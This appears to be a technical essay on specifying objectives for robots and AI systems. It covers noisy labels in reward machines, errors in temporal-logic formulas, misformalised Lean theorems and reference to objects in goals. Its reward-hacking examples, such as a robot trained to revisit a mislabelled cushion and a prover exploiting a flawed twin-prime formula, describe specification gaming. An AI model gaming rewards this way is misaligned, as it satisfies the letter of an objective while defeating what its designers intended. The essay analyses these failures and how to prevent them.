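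Common Logic is a standard for exchanging such files between different computer systems. Its scope statement, as published by BSI, the British standards body, includes formal interpretations of the symbols but explicitly excludes computer-based methods for relating symbols to individuals in the real world. This exclusion is sensible because no further formulas in the standard could make that connection. The first warehouse has to send something besides formulas, such as a photograph of the red box or the barcode on its side, and both warehouses have to agree on whether a box and its detached lid count as one object or two.

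## How exact objectives fail in use

Suppose the second warehouse gets the photograph of the red box and trains a camera program on it. Brought(r, k) is now about the right box at both warehouses, but a robot can still collect its reward without doing what anyone wanted. The camera program may report the red box in the kitchen when it isn't there. Or the labels may all be correct and the formula true, but the engineers meant something else by it. These problems need separate fixes, one to the camera program and the other to the formula.

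### What training does to a 2% error rate

Suppose the camera program wrongly reports the box in 2% of views of a kitchen that doesn't contain it. The episode ends with a reward of 1 the first time the program reports the box, and the robot gets up to 50 views. If the errors are independent, the program has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of labeling all 50 views correctly. A robot that delivers nothing therefore has about a 64% chance of earning the reward.

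That calculation assumes a robot that looks around aimlessly. Training makes false rewards more common, because it reinforces whatever came before a reward. Suppose the errors all come from a red cushion that the program always mistakes for the box, and that appears in 2% of the views. Delivering the box takes 20 steps and looking at the cushion takes 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delivery is worth 0.12 and the cushion 0.59. Once the robot has found the cushion, it learns to go there in every episode. A test of the program on ordinary views would still show a 2% error rate, but every reward the robot now collects comes from the cushion. Even if the program mistook the cushion for the box only one time in four, a single visit would be worth 0.15, still more than a real delivery.

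One repair is to require two reports in a row. If errors are independent, this cuts the chance of a false success from 64% to at most 2%, because there are 49 pairs of successive views, each with a 0.04% chance of two errors. It does not help with the cushion, because the errors there share a cause and the second view produces the same error as the first.

### Gold, a red light and a dirty kitchen

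In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a system ignores such shared causes. Their agents have a correct reward machine, but when they act they have only a fallible estimator of the true labels. They receive the true rewards during training, so unlike the robot with the cushion, they earn nothing for a false label. However, an agent's estimate of the machine's state can still be wrong, and the agent's policy relies on that estimate.

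In the simplest of the four test environments, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It has a probability for each cell of the grid that digging there yields gold. For one pyrite cell this probability is 0.6. Li and colleagues compared three ways of keeping track of the machine's state:

- With hard labels, the agent treats a statement as true if its probability is at least 50%.
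- With independent updating, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state and counts every look as fresh evidence.
- With whole-history estimation, a model predicts the machine's state from everything the agent has seen and done so far.

Independent updating overestimates the probability that the agent has gold when it digs more than once in the same place. In a cell with a 0.3 probability of gold, the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to having gold after one dig, 0.51 after two, and 0.97 after ten. The true probability stays at 0.3, because either all ten digs yield gold or none of them does.

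| Environment | Hard labels | Independent updating | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs in the 0.6 cell and heads for the depot | digs in the same cell again and again | digs in several cells |
| Traffic light | reverses through the crossing, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | goes in and finishes the chores | wanders around outside | goes in and finishes the chores |

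In the traffic environment, the agent has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses into the crossing. The light is usually not red, so the agent with hard labels always concludes that it has broken no rule. In the kitchen environment, each of three chores has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent can't see which from outside. Under independent updating, its belief that a given chore has been done rises to 98% after ten steps in the foyer, so it has no reason to go in. Hard labels work there only because one in three happens to be less than half, which makes the agent assume that everything still needs doing.

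Whole-history estimation performed almost as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four environments. Agents that relied on memory alone, without the reward machine, made little progress in any of them. In three of the environments, these agents were recurrent neural networks, which have a memory. The drawback of whole-history estimation is the data it needs. In gold mining, counting only the first dig in each cell was enough, but in each of the other three environments the model had to learn from 2,000 episodes labelled with the true machine state. Each new task also needs its own model.

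In the fourth environment, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and all three methods learned to do it. The estimators were least certain when the car stayed near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and Li and colleagues think that the trained car avoided this by driving closer. Training can teach a system to avoid situations in which its labels are doubtful when the rewards are true, but it can teach the system to seek them out when the doubtful labels themselves produce the reward, as with the cushion.

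### Learned machines and learned labels

A sensor's accuracy can give a misleading idea of how far to trust its reports. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office grid with 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. The sensor detects a coffee machine 99% of the time when there is one, and stays silent 99% of the time when there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a report of coffee is correct is

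(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

About a third of the reports are false, because cells without coffee are much more common. Parac and colleagues use independent updating and acknowledge its flaw. An agent that stays in the same cell and keeps getting the same report raises its belief from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, though it has learned nothing new. They found that this had little practical effect in their experiments.

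Prob-IRM has to learn the reward machine as well as the policy. It samples many possible label sequences from each noisy episode and searches for a simple machine that fits the more reliable ones. On most tasks it did about as well as an agent with a correct, hand-written machine, even with sensors that were right only 80% of the time. An older method that assumes perfect labels did well on most tasks without noise, but much worse with noise.

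With sensors that were 80% accurate, the agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. At that accuracy, the chance of five correct detections in a row is only 33%, so the learner sees few clean examples of success. Results with hard labels also depended on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, the agent learned the coffee task, but with 0.9 it rejected every report and learned nothing.

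A formula that is exactly right under perfect labels can be a worse objective than a learned one when the labels are noisy. When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors noisy on the coffee task, the learned machine did better than the correct one. The agent's rewards came from its belief about the machine's state, and the episode ended once the agent was at least 50% confident that the task was over. With the correct machine, false detections added a little probability to the "finished" state at every step, so some episodes ended before the agent had done the job. That probability grew more slowly with the learned machine.

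A reward machine learned from past episodes can leave out part of the task. Suppose the task is to bring coffee to the office, and the only way in leads past the coffee machine, so that every episode that reaches the office includes coffee. Prob-IRM would then learn "reach the office" and leave coffee out, because that reward machine is simpler and fits all the data. If somebody later opened a second door, the agent would arrive without coffee and count the task as done. Parac and colleagues also assume that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance because a person is watching. The method therefore needs perfect labels for the outcome of the whole task, though not for its parts.

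*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) removes the designer's labels. Its system learns the labelling function and the automaton together from rewards and raw observations, such as 64 × 64 pixel images. It generally beat recurrent networks, most clearly on tasks with something to avoid, where each violation brings an immediate penalty. Dewidar and Umili gave the system the correct number of symbols, five, which a designer would usually not know.

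Symbols learned this way have no names, so anyone who wants to know whether the third symbol stands for lava has to look at the pictures that trigger it. The system also treats the rewards it receives as correct. If those rewards had come from a camera that mistakes cushions for boxes, "box or red cushion" would be the right thing for it to learn.

### When a model may answer "unknown"

Large pretrained models can evaluate predicates that have no trained classifier. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, without extra training, for the colour of the agent's cell in the traffic environment. GPT-4o was nearly as useful as a classifier trained for the task, though the grids were simple and computer-drawn, and there was only one question to answer.

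If a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, must answer "true" or "false", its answer is a guess whenever the picture doesn't show enough to tell. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) adds a third answer, "unknown". For the predicate Empty, the robot stores two facts about each cup: whether it is known to be empty, and whether it is known not to be empty. If neither holds, the value is unknown and the robot may plan an action to find out, such as looking into the cup from above. In other tasks it has to open drawers or weigh sealed boxes.

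The planner handles such actions by treating the observation as something it can choose. It plans as if the cup is empty, looks, and makes a new plan if the cup is full. In simulation, this did better than either letting the vision-language model plan directly or using it only to estimate the state. The team also ran the system on a physical four-legged robot, Spot.

The third value, "unknown", covers cases in which the robot hasn't looked yet, but not those in which it looked and got it wrong. The planning model treats every observation as correct and leaves surprises to replanning, which stops when the robot registers the goal as reached. If the robot mistakes a glass of clear water for an empty one, it throws the glass in the bin, records a success and never checks again. "Unknown" doesn't help with vagueness either. If a cup has a few drops in the bottom, the robot can see everything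 in it, and whether the cup is empty is still unsettled.

### The missing "always"

Formulas can go wrong even when every label is right. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their research after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to linear temporal logic contained a mistake, and nobody else in the room seemed to notice. They first collected questions and typical wrong answers from 90 students in an applied logic course, then tested three more groups. Participants translated English sentences into formulas and formulas into English, and judged whether given traces satisfied given formulas. These were the error rates for translation:

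| Participants | English to formula | Formula to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic before | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The researchers wrote only two formulas each, so their 28% comes from 58 answers. Still, most of them worked in formal methods, and the sentences described simple things such as three coloured lights. Every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and anyone who specifies an objective in logic has to write them.

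The most common mistake in writing was to leave out G, "always". Suppose a designer wants the robot's cutting blade to be off whenever the robot is in the kitchen:

G(Kitchen → BladeOff)

Without the G, the formula is Kitchen → BladeOff, which applies only to the first instant of the trace. If the robot starts in the hall, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true whatever the robot later does with its blade. People easily overlook the missing G because in English, "if the robot is in the kitchen, the blade is off" would normally mean at all times.

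Many participants also misunderstood "until" (U). Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought that φ₁ U φ₂ could be true even if φ₂ never happened. Someone who believes this might write (¬Study) U Kitchen just to keep the robot out of the study before it has been to the kitchen, without realizing that the formula also requires the robot to go to the kitchen.

Several participants read G(Red → (X¬Red ∧ XX Red)) as a light that blinks forever, but it is also true of a light that never comes on. Another common mistake was G(Red) U ¬Red, presumably meant for a light that stays on for a while and then goes off. If the light is on at the first instant, G(Red) requires it to stay on forever, so it can't go off later. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but by the usual rule for U it is equivalent to ¬Red, because nothing has to hold beforehand if the light is off at the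 first instant.

A much larger collection of mistakes comes from Alloy, a language for modelling software that combines first-order formulas with temporal operators. Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024), in *Right or Wrong*, analysed 93,283 attempts that students had submitted to a teaching website, which compares each attempt with a hidden reference formula. About 24% of attempts were correct in both first-order and temporal logic. These counts include repeated tries by the same student and formulas that didn't compile. Excluding formulas that didn't compile, the figures rise to 34% for first-order logic and 30% for temporal logic.

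One exercise is to write a rule that a protected file is never in the trash. The example of a faulty answer leaves out "always", so it forbids protected files in the trash at the start but allows them there a moment later. Formulas that were too permissive, but not also too strict, made up around 15% of first-order and temporal attempts, about twice the share in simpler kinds of logic. In an objective, being too permissive is the more dangerous error, because the robot can earn its reward while breaking the intended rule, and the error can go unnoticed. When a formula is too strict, the robot fails to earn its reward and somebody investigates.

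Language models make similar mistakes when they translate requirements into formal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) lists what was wrong with the failed translations. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, in 29 a basic statement was badly formulated, and in 23 the formula could be true even when the system had violated the requirement. Another 18 lacked a temporal operator. Only two had faulty syntax, which software can find without knowing what the requirement was meant to say.

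### Looking for the plan that loses

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can catch mistakes in a formula by reading it before a robot uses it. The 62 participants, some of whom knew formal methods, saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic. They had to determine whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. They could answer yes; no, because some permitted plan loses; or no, because no plan can meet the specification.

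On average, people got 45% right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing evenly among the three answers. They did fairly well when the specification was sound, but were wrong more often than right when it permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it, though the question was about every plan the specification permitted. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

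Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that said people can interpret formulas. None had tested this on anyone besides its own authors.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on which Siu also worked, some participants had to work through examples. This time there were 55 participants and only two possible answers, valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50%. One group just answered. The other two groups first had to draw permitted paths on the map. They needed three that won to call a specification valid, or one that lost to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, software checked whether each path met the specification.

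The group that only answered got 62% right, the group that drew paths 66%, and the group that also had the software 67%. These differences were not statistically significant. The rule for "valid" may be part of the reason. A specification can permit three winning paths and a losing one, and people who draw only the winning ones get more evidence for what they already believe.

The specifications in both studies were about movement on a small grid with opponents that stood still, and winning had an exact definition. For most real objectives, though, the reader has only a rough idea of what would count as losing.

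### Proofs of the wrong theorem

AI systems that search for mathematical proofs can have an objective with almost no measurement error. Such a system receives a theorem as a formula and is rewarded when a proof checker, such as the one in the programming language Lean, accepts every step of its proof. Because the checker is so reliable, if something goes wrong, the fault is almost always in how the theorem was stated.

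The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Suppose somebody writes it as follows, with variables for natural numbers:

∀N ∃p ∃q (p > N ∧ q > N ∧ Prime(p) ∧ Prime(q) ∧ ¬(p = q) ∧ p − q ≤ 2)

This formula looks right because it seems to say that, however large N is, two different primes above it differ by at most 2. But natural numbers can't be negative, so in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. For N = 100, the primes p = 101 and q = 997 satisfy the formula, since 101 − 997 counts as 0. The formula therefore requires only two different primes above every N, which follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. A system that searches for the easiest proof would find this one at once and earn its full reward. Replacing the last two conditions with q = p + 2 avoids the problem.

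A slip can also make the formal version of a true theorem false. Fermat's Last Theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so if the writer forgets to exclude it, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. Contradictory conditions make a statement true regardless of its conclusion. Any statement about every natural number below 0 is true because there are none, just as the formula about the blinking light is true when the light never comes on.

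The definitions need checking too, because a statement can use terms defined in another file. If Prime(p) means "divisible only by 1 and itself", then 1 is prime, which slightly changes the meaning of theorems about primes. Trying to prove a few small facts, such as Prime(2), ¬Prime(1) and ¬Prime(4), would catch this. One can test the faulty twin prime formula by replacing the 2 with 0. Two different primes can't differ by 0, but the altered formula is still provable. The proof system can run such tests itself by trying to prove absurd variants of a statement or to derive a contradiction from the statement's conditions.

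### Test cases, English and a second author

A designer can test a robot's formula in the same way, by writing short traces, deciding in advance which should count as success, and comparing these decisions with the formula's truth values. Traces that should succeed reveal formulas that are too strict, and traces that should fail reveal formulas that are too permissive. In the blade example, one trace that should fail has the robot start in the hall and then enter the kitchen with the blade running. The formula without "always" is true of this trace, which exposes a mistake that a test set of only good behaviour would miss.

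People have to think of the bad cases, which participants in the capture-the-flag studies found difficult. Software can help by generating examples. *STL Debugger*, described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), shows signals that satisfy a formula, so that the writer can notice unwanted ones and revise the formula. The researchers used it to formalise dangerous driving situations and found it helpful even with their own background in logic, which is encouraging but isn't a controlled test. Even after seeing a wrong scenario, people can struggle to correct the formula, as both novices and experts did in a study of Alloy cited by Jovanovic and Sullivan. Examples that satisfy a formula also can't show the writer a good outcome that the formula excludes.

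Translating the formula back into English is easy, but the evidence that it helps is poor. Siu and colleagues showed participants some specifications as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English but were not significantly more accurate with it. A literal translation also brings back the ambiguity that the formula removed. For example, "Red is on until green is on" is a fair translation of Red U Green, but it doesn't make clear whether green has to come on at all. A useful translation would state the consequences explicitly: "green must come on at some point, and red must be on at every moment before that".

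A second person can instead write the formula independently from the same English order, and a computer can check whether the two versions are equivalent. For LTLf this is always possible, because software can translate both formulas into automata and compare them. If they differ, the computer produces a trace that satisfies only one of them, and the two people can discuss that trace instead of the symbols. For theorem statements, a prover can try to show that each version implies the other. The Alloy website similarly compares a user's formula with a hidden reference formula, but it searches only small worlds, for example with up to three files and ten steps.

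The check fails when both authors make the same mistake, and their errors aren't independent. If they were, two people who each get 28% of formulas wrong, like the researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study, would both be wrong about 8% of the time, and not always in the same way. But the 12,459 Alloy attempts whose only error was being too permissive had just 1,225 different meanings, or about seven for each exercise. Some of this repetition comes from students submitting the same idea twice, but much of it probably comes from different people leaving out the same "always". Agreement is weaker evidence when errors have a common cause, so two copies of one language model would be a particularly poor choice of authors.

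Reporting uncertainty helps mainly with measurement errors. A robot that can answer "unknown" has a reason to look again, and a designer can make the reward depend on how sure the robot is that it succeeded. Neither helps when a formula is wrong because it lacks "always", since the robot can be certain that the formula as written is true. Asking whoever wrote the formula doesn't help much either, given how confident the experts were in their wrong answers.

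Disagreement between versions is a better sign of doubt about a formula. If two authors can't settle which version is right, the designer can give the reward only when both are true, just as a cautious designer might count a room as tidy only if it is tidy on every sharpening. This protects against a version that is too permissive, as long as the other isn't permissive in the same way. But if one version is too strict, the robot may have no way to get the reward. The same method works for labels if the second sensor has different weaknesses from the first. For example, a scale under the kitchen shelf would distinguish a cushion from a nine-kilogram box.

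## Naming and describing the objects in a goal

A robot with a reliable camera, an accurate scale and a correct definition of "box" can still fetch the wrong box. Any of several heavy boxes will do for holding a door open, but someone who wants the box with their letters in it will accept only that one. The formula has to distinguish these cases, and the robot has to work out which object to pick up.

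### Relief from slooplessness

Quine's example was "I want a sloop", a sloop being a kind of sailing boat. As Crawford (2012), in *De Re and De Dicto Explanation of Action*, recounts, the speaker may want a particular sloop, or may want only what Quine called "relief from slooplessness". The position of the quantifier separates the two readings:

- **Any sloop:** I want it to be true that ∃x (Sloop(x) ∧ Have(me, x)).
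- **A particular sloop:** ∃x (Sloop(x) ∧ I want it to be true that Have(me, x)).

An objective contains only what follows "I want it to be true that". This is a complete sentence if I want any sloop at all, but if I want a particular sloop, it is Have(me, x), which is neither true nor false because no quantifier binds x. The designer has to replace x with a name for that sloop, such as s, giving Have(me, s).

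If the speaker already owns a different sloop, the any-sloop goal is true from the start and the agent does nothing. If s sinks, an agent with the goal Have(me, s) has permanently failed, while an agent with the any-sloop goal can buy another sloop.

### Names that stay put

The name s is useful only if it stands for the same boat whatever the agent does. In *Donnellan's Distinction and a Computational Model of Reference*, Kronfeld defines a rigid designator as an expression that picks out the same individual in every possible world where that individual exists. For a robot, the relevant possible worlds are the situations it could still bring about.

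If a and b are rigid names and a = b is true in one such situation, then it is true in every such situation.

1. In w, both names stand for one object. Call it d.
2. Since a is rigid, it stands for d in any other situation v where d exists.
3. Since b is rigid, it also stands for d in v.
4. So a = b is true in v.

A rigid name stands for the same object in every situation where that object exists. So if two rigid names both stand for an object d in one situation, they both stand for d in every situation where d exists. Philosophers call this the necessity of identity. The logic needs a convention for situations where d doesn't exist, for instance that the names still stand for d. Likewise, if two rigid names stand for different objects in one situation, they do so in every situation where both objects exist.

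The proof fails for descriptions because a description can pick out different objects in different situations:

| Situation | r | The box nearest the door | Are they identical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | red box | red box | yes |
| After the robot has carried the red box to the kitchen | red box | blue box | no |

If a designer writes the goal "the box nearest the door is in the kitchen" and tests it at the end, the robot hasn't finished after this trip, because the blue box is now nearest the door and has to be brought to the kitchen too. Replacing the name r in a goal with a description of the box can change which outcomes count as success, but replacing it with another rigid name for the same box, such as "H123", never does.

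An agent may still not know that two descriptions refer to the same object. Crawford retells a story of Quine's in which Ralph thinks that a man he has seen in a brown hat is a spy. Ralph has also seen a man at the beach, whom he considers a pillar of the community. He doesn't know that both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. A guard robot with Ralph's beliefs and orders to follow the spy would follow Ortcutt when he wore the hat and ignore him at the beach.

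Speakers often use a description as if it were a name. Kronfeld's example is "the man over there with a glass of white wine", which can pick out a guest whose glass contains grape juice. A robot that translates the phrase into predicates and searches for a match will find either nobody or another guest who really is drinking white wine. Kronfeld notes that a speaker can also use a description rigidly without knowing who or what fits it. A designer can do this by adding a time, as in "the box that was nearest the door at nine this morning". Even if nobody knows yet which box that was, the description refers to the same box in every outcome the robot can still bring about, because all those outcomes share the same morning.

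### When two names mean two things

Rigidity doesn't prevent two names from standing for the same object. The unique names assumption does, by requiring that different names always stand for different objects. Soutchanski (2026) writes it out for a planning problem with boxes and trucks, as a list of inequalities such as ¬(T₁ = T₂). Another of his axioms states that only boxes B₄ and B₅ can be inside truck T₃:

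∀x ∀y (¬(x = B₄) ∧ ¬(x = B₅) ∧ y = T₃ → ¬In(x, y))

A planner can conclude that B₁ is not in that truck only if it is given that B₁ is neither B₄ nor B₅. Without these inequalities, "B₁" might be a second name for B₄. Eight names need 28 inequalities and a hundred names need 4,950, so planners commonly build in the rule that different names refer to different objects.

The unique names assumption causes trouble when an object has two names. AIDDL's *Planning and Goal Reasoning*, a help page for a planning framework, gives the example of a user who sends a robot to the kitchen when the planner knows locations only by names like "loc-a". Under the assumption, "kitchen" and "loc-a" would have to be different places. The framework therefore translates the goal before planning starts, following a graph of sub-class relations from the user's symbol until it reaches one the planner knows. In a house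 with two kitchens, the graph would lead to both, and a search that stopped at the first match would pick one arbitrarily.

### "The file currently named paper.tex"

Some goals describe an object in a way that stops being true once the agent achieves them. In *Leap Before You Look*, Golden gives the example "find the file currently named paper.tex, and rename it to kr.tex", which he says most planners can't express. The agent in the paper is the Internet Softbot, a program that carries out users' goals with Unix commands and internet services. Its planner uses SADL (Sensory Action Description Language).

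Planners ordinarily test a goal in the final state. Tested there, the obvious formula contradicts itself, because a file has only one name at a time:

∃f (Name(f) = paper.tex ∧ Name(f) = kr.tex)

Dropping the first half leaves ∃f Name(f) = kr.tex, and renaming any file at all will make that true. SADL solves the problem by marking each part of a goal with an annotation. In a slightly simplified notation, the order becomes

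initially(Name(f) = paper.tex) ∧ satisfy(Name(f) = kr.tex)

The annotation "initially" refers to when the agent received the goal, and "satisfy" refers to the end of the plan. In SADL, the free variable f means "there is an f", with the widest possible scope, so both parts concern the same file. Suppose the directory contains paper.tex and notes.tex.

| What the softbot does | One file has both names at the end | Some file is named kr.tex at the end | SADL goal |
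|---|---|---|---|
| Renames paper.tex to kr.tex | false | true | true |
| Renames notes.tex to kr.tex | false | true | false |
| Deletes paper.tex and creates an empty kr.tex | false | true | false |
| Swaps the two files' names, then renames the new paper.tex to kr.tex | false | true | false |

Both annotations also require the softbot to know, at the end, that the file is now called kr.tex and was called paper.tex at the start. Golden points out that an agent can't achieve an "initially" goal by changing whether the statement inside it is true, since this only obscures what was true before. A softbot that renames a file without checking its old name may have renamed the right one, but it has also removed the easiest way to find out.

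A third annotation, "hands-off", forbids the agent to change something. This is useful when the user asks a question, such as which file is named paper.tex. If there is no such file, a softbot with only a "satisfy" goal could rename notes.tex to paper.tex and report success. "Hands-off" on file names prevents that. It can't replace "initially" in the renaming order, because it would forbid the change the user wants, but it can protect whatever the order doesn't mention, such as the text inside the file.

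Using the same variable for the truth value at both times gives another kind of goal:

initially(Compressed(f), v) ∧ satisfy(Compressed(f), v)

Here v is the starting truth value, "true" or "false". Under Weld and Etzioni's restore constraints, the softbot may unpack the file as long as it packs it again.

In a later language, Golden (1999), in *Acting on information*, builds the two times into the arrow. The part to the left of the arrow refers to the initial situation and the part to the right to the final one. The renaming order can then be written as

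∀f (Name(f) = paper.tex → Name(f) = kr.tex)

With an ordinary arrow and a test in the final state, the softbot could satisfy this line by deleting paper.tex, since no file would then meet the "if" part. Deletion doesn't satisfy the goal with Golden's arrow, but his version still differs from the SADL version. If no file was called paper.tex at the start, the arrow goal is true without any action and the SADL goal is impossible. If two directories each contain a paper.tex, the arrow goal requires the softbot to rename both, while the SADL goal requires only one. The user who said "the file" presumably assumed there was exactly one, but neither formula includes that assumption.

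Golden's example is a block list for email. The user wants it to contain the address of everyone who has sent a message with "MAKE MONEY FAST" in the subject line. A list of everyone who has ever written to the user would satisfy the one-way arrow, but it would block mail from all of them. Golden therefore adds a strict arrow, which allows only the addresses that fit the description.

### Which Mitchell?

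An earlier paper on the same softbot, by Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, discusses the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). The user fills in a form, and the softbot translates it into a goal. In the notation used here, the goal is

∀d (Memo(d) ∧ About(d, budget) ∧ ¬Contains(d, "draft") → DeliveredTo(d, obj341))

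The goal still refers to the memos by description, so it covers every document that fits. It now refers to the recipient as obj341, an internal name for one person. The softbot has to find out who that person is before it plans the delivery.

Writing the recipient as "some p who is called Mitchell and works at CMU" would be a mistake, because any Mitchell at CMU would fit that description. If ∃p came after ∀d, the softbot could even send each memo to a different Mitchell.

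When a full name is missing, the softbot asks the user only if several people share the last name. Some last names are unique, such as Etzioni and Weld's example of Satyanarayanan, and a question would then only annoy the user. The softbot can't rely on its own records to check this, because if it knows one Mitchell at CMU, there may be others it hasn't come across. It therefore runs the command "finger mitchell@cmu.edu", which lists all of them. It also records that it now knows every Mitchell at CMU, so it doesn't have to search again next time.

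If the user left out CMU, the softbot would have to search the whole internet for Mitchells. It first estimates how much work such a search would take, and if that is too much, it asks for a workplace, a city or a field of interest. In Etzioni and Weld's experience, partly constrained goals worked best, such as a request for an alert when Etzioni logs in to any computer-science machine at his university. Such goals avoid both long questioning and very large searches.

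Checking for a unique match detects when a description fits several Mitchells, but not when the description is wrong. If the user's Mitchell works at another university, and CMU employs exactly one other Mitchell, the softbot finds a unique match and sends that person the budget. Etzioni and Weld suggest that an agent could also consider the context, such as a recent email from one of the Mitchells, but their softbot didn't yet do this.

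### Knowing which can to lift

A robot cannot call up a list of every heavy can in a building. In *Specifying and achieving goals in open uncertain robot-manipulation domains*, Kaelbling, LaGrassa and Lozano-Pérez (2021) therefore have the robot plan physical actions to find out which objects a description applies to, just as it plans its other actions. It may have to search a room or pick something up before it can identify the objects its goal refers to.

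The robot keeps a record of each object it has noticed, with probabilities for the object's type, position, colour and weight. Each record has an internal name such as o₂, which Kaelbling and colleagues call an anchor. It has no meaning for people, but it always refers to the same record. People describe objects with denoting expressions, for example

λx. Can(x) ∧ Green(x) ∧ Heavy(x)

where λx means "being an x such that". Den(expr, o) is the statement that the expression applies to object o, and B(φ, p) means that the robot believes φ with a probability of at least p. The order to put a heavy green can on the desk is

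∃o (B(Den(expr, o), 0.9) ∧ B(On(o, desk), 0.9))

Quine's distinction reappears in the position of ∃. Because ∃ is outside B, there must be a particular object that the robot believes is a heavy green can. Suppose a tray holds eleven green cans, each with an independent 20% chance of being heavy. The chance that at least one is heavy is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91%. If ∃ were inside B, this would meet the 0.9 threshold, and the robot could push the whole tray onto the desk without weighing any cans. With ∃ outside B, the robot has to find one can that meets the threshold on its own.

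To compute the probability that an expression applies to an object, the robot treats the properties as independent. It multiplies the probabilities for "and", and uses p + q − pq for "or". Descriptions that require many properties are therefore hard to satisfy. An object with a 95% chance of having each of three properties has only an 86% chance of having all three, which is below the threshold.

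The robot can't act on a description alone. It can carry out "place o₂ on the desk" but not "place λx. Green(x) on the desk", because its arm needs a position to reach for. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore add a precondition, written KRD, to every operation on an object: the robot must know a rigid designator of that object, and only anchors count as rigid designators. The idea goes back to work by the AI researcher Robert Moore. In Golden's example of a safe, an agent can execute dial(31-24-15) but not dial(combination(safe)), even though both may describe the same action.

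Moore also required the agent to know in advance that the action would achieve its goal. Golden rejects this condition because it would prevent an agent from dialling 31-24-15 to find out whether that is the combination, since the agent would have to know the answer first. It would also rule out trying every combination in turn.

The robot can obtain an anchor for a described object by examining an object it already knows about or by searching a region it hasn't explored. Each step has a weight of −log p, where p is its chance of success. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to work.

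In Kaelbling and colleagues' main example, "heavy" means at least 400 grams. The robot starts with three objects on the table in front of it: a green box (o₁), a green can (o₂) and a blue can (o₃). The search then goes as follows:

1. The robot chooses o₂, which is probably a can and almost certainly green. Only its weight is unknown, so the robot plans to lift it, on the optimistic assumption that it will turn out to be heavy.
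2. It moves the green box out of the way, looks at o₂ to locate it precisely, and picks it up. The can weighs 100 grams.
3. No known object now has a reasonable chance of fitting the description, so the robot makes a new plan. The plan contains a placeholder for a can that it hopes to find in an unexplored region.
4. It sees a green object there, too far from the known ones to be any of them, and records it as o₄. The placeholder gives way to this anchor.
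5. It puts down o₂, which it is still holding, and lifts o₄. This can weighs 500 grams, and the robot places it on the desk.

The 0.9 threshold is demanding. The robot gave o₂ only an 80% chance of being a can, so under the multiplication rule o₂ would have failed even at 500 grams unless a second look had raised that chance. The robot gave o₄ a 91% chance of being a can, so the product of the probabilities for "green" and "heavy" had to reach almost 99%.

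Kaelbling and colleagues also ran the system on a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels. It had to move a heavy object to the table on its right and could choose between two oil bottles, one nearly full and one nearly empty. In the run they describe, it lifted the nearly empty bottle first, sensed that it was light, and took the other. It also succeeded after they moved the bottles and switched their order, though they report no success rate. When asked for a green object from a table holding a green can and a green box, it reliably took the box, which was correct because either object fitted the description.

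### "The can" and "a can"

Someone who asks for "the heavy green can" usually has one can in mind. Kaelbling and colleagues consider definite descriptions like this very important, but their system doesn't handle them. On the standard analysis, the goal would need a clause that rules out a second match:

∃x (HGC(x) ∧ ∀y (HGC(y) → y = x) ∧ On(x, desk))

where HGC(x) means that x is a heavy green can. The second clause is much harder for a robot to establish than the rest. Suppose it holds a can that fits the description with a probability of 97%, and four cupboards remain unopened, each with a 5% chance of containing another heavy green can. The probability that the can in its hand is the only one is 0.97 × 0.95⁴, or about 79%. It has to search three of the four cupboards, and find nothing, before the figure passes 90%. All this time it may already be holding the right can.

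The softbot could easily check for other Mitchells because one command listed them all. The designer of a household robot can make the check easier by restricting y to the cans in this room or on this table, which is often what people mean. If the robot then finds two heavy green cans, it should ask which one the speaker meant.

### "Me", "here" and "my user"

Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", which stand for different things depending on who uses them and when. Lespérance and Levesque (1990), in *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans*, show that robots need them. Their robot moves about on a grid and can pick up whatever is on its own square. Suppose it is standing at position (4, 7) and knows that there is a box at (4, 7). It may still be unable to get the box, because it may not know where it is standing. If it knows only that there is a box here, it can pick the box up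 without knowing any coordinates.

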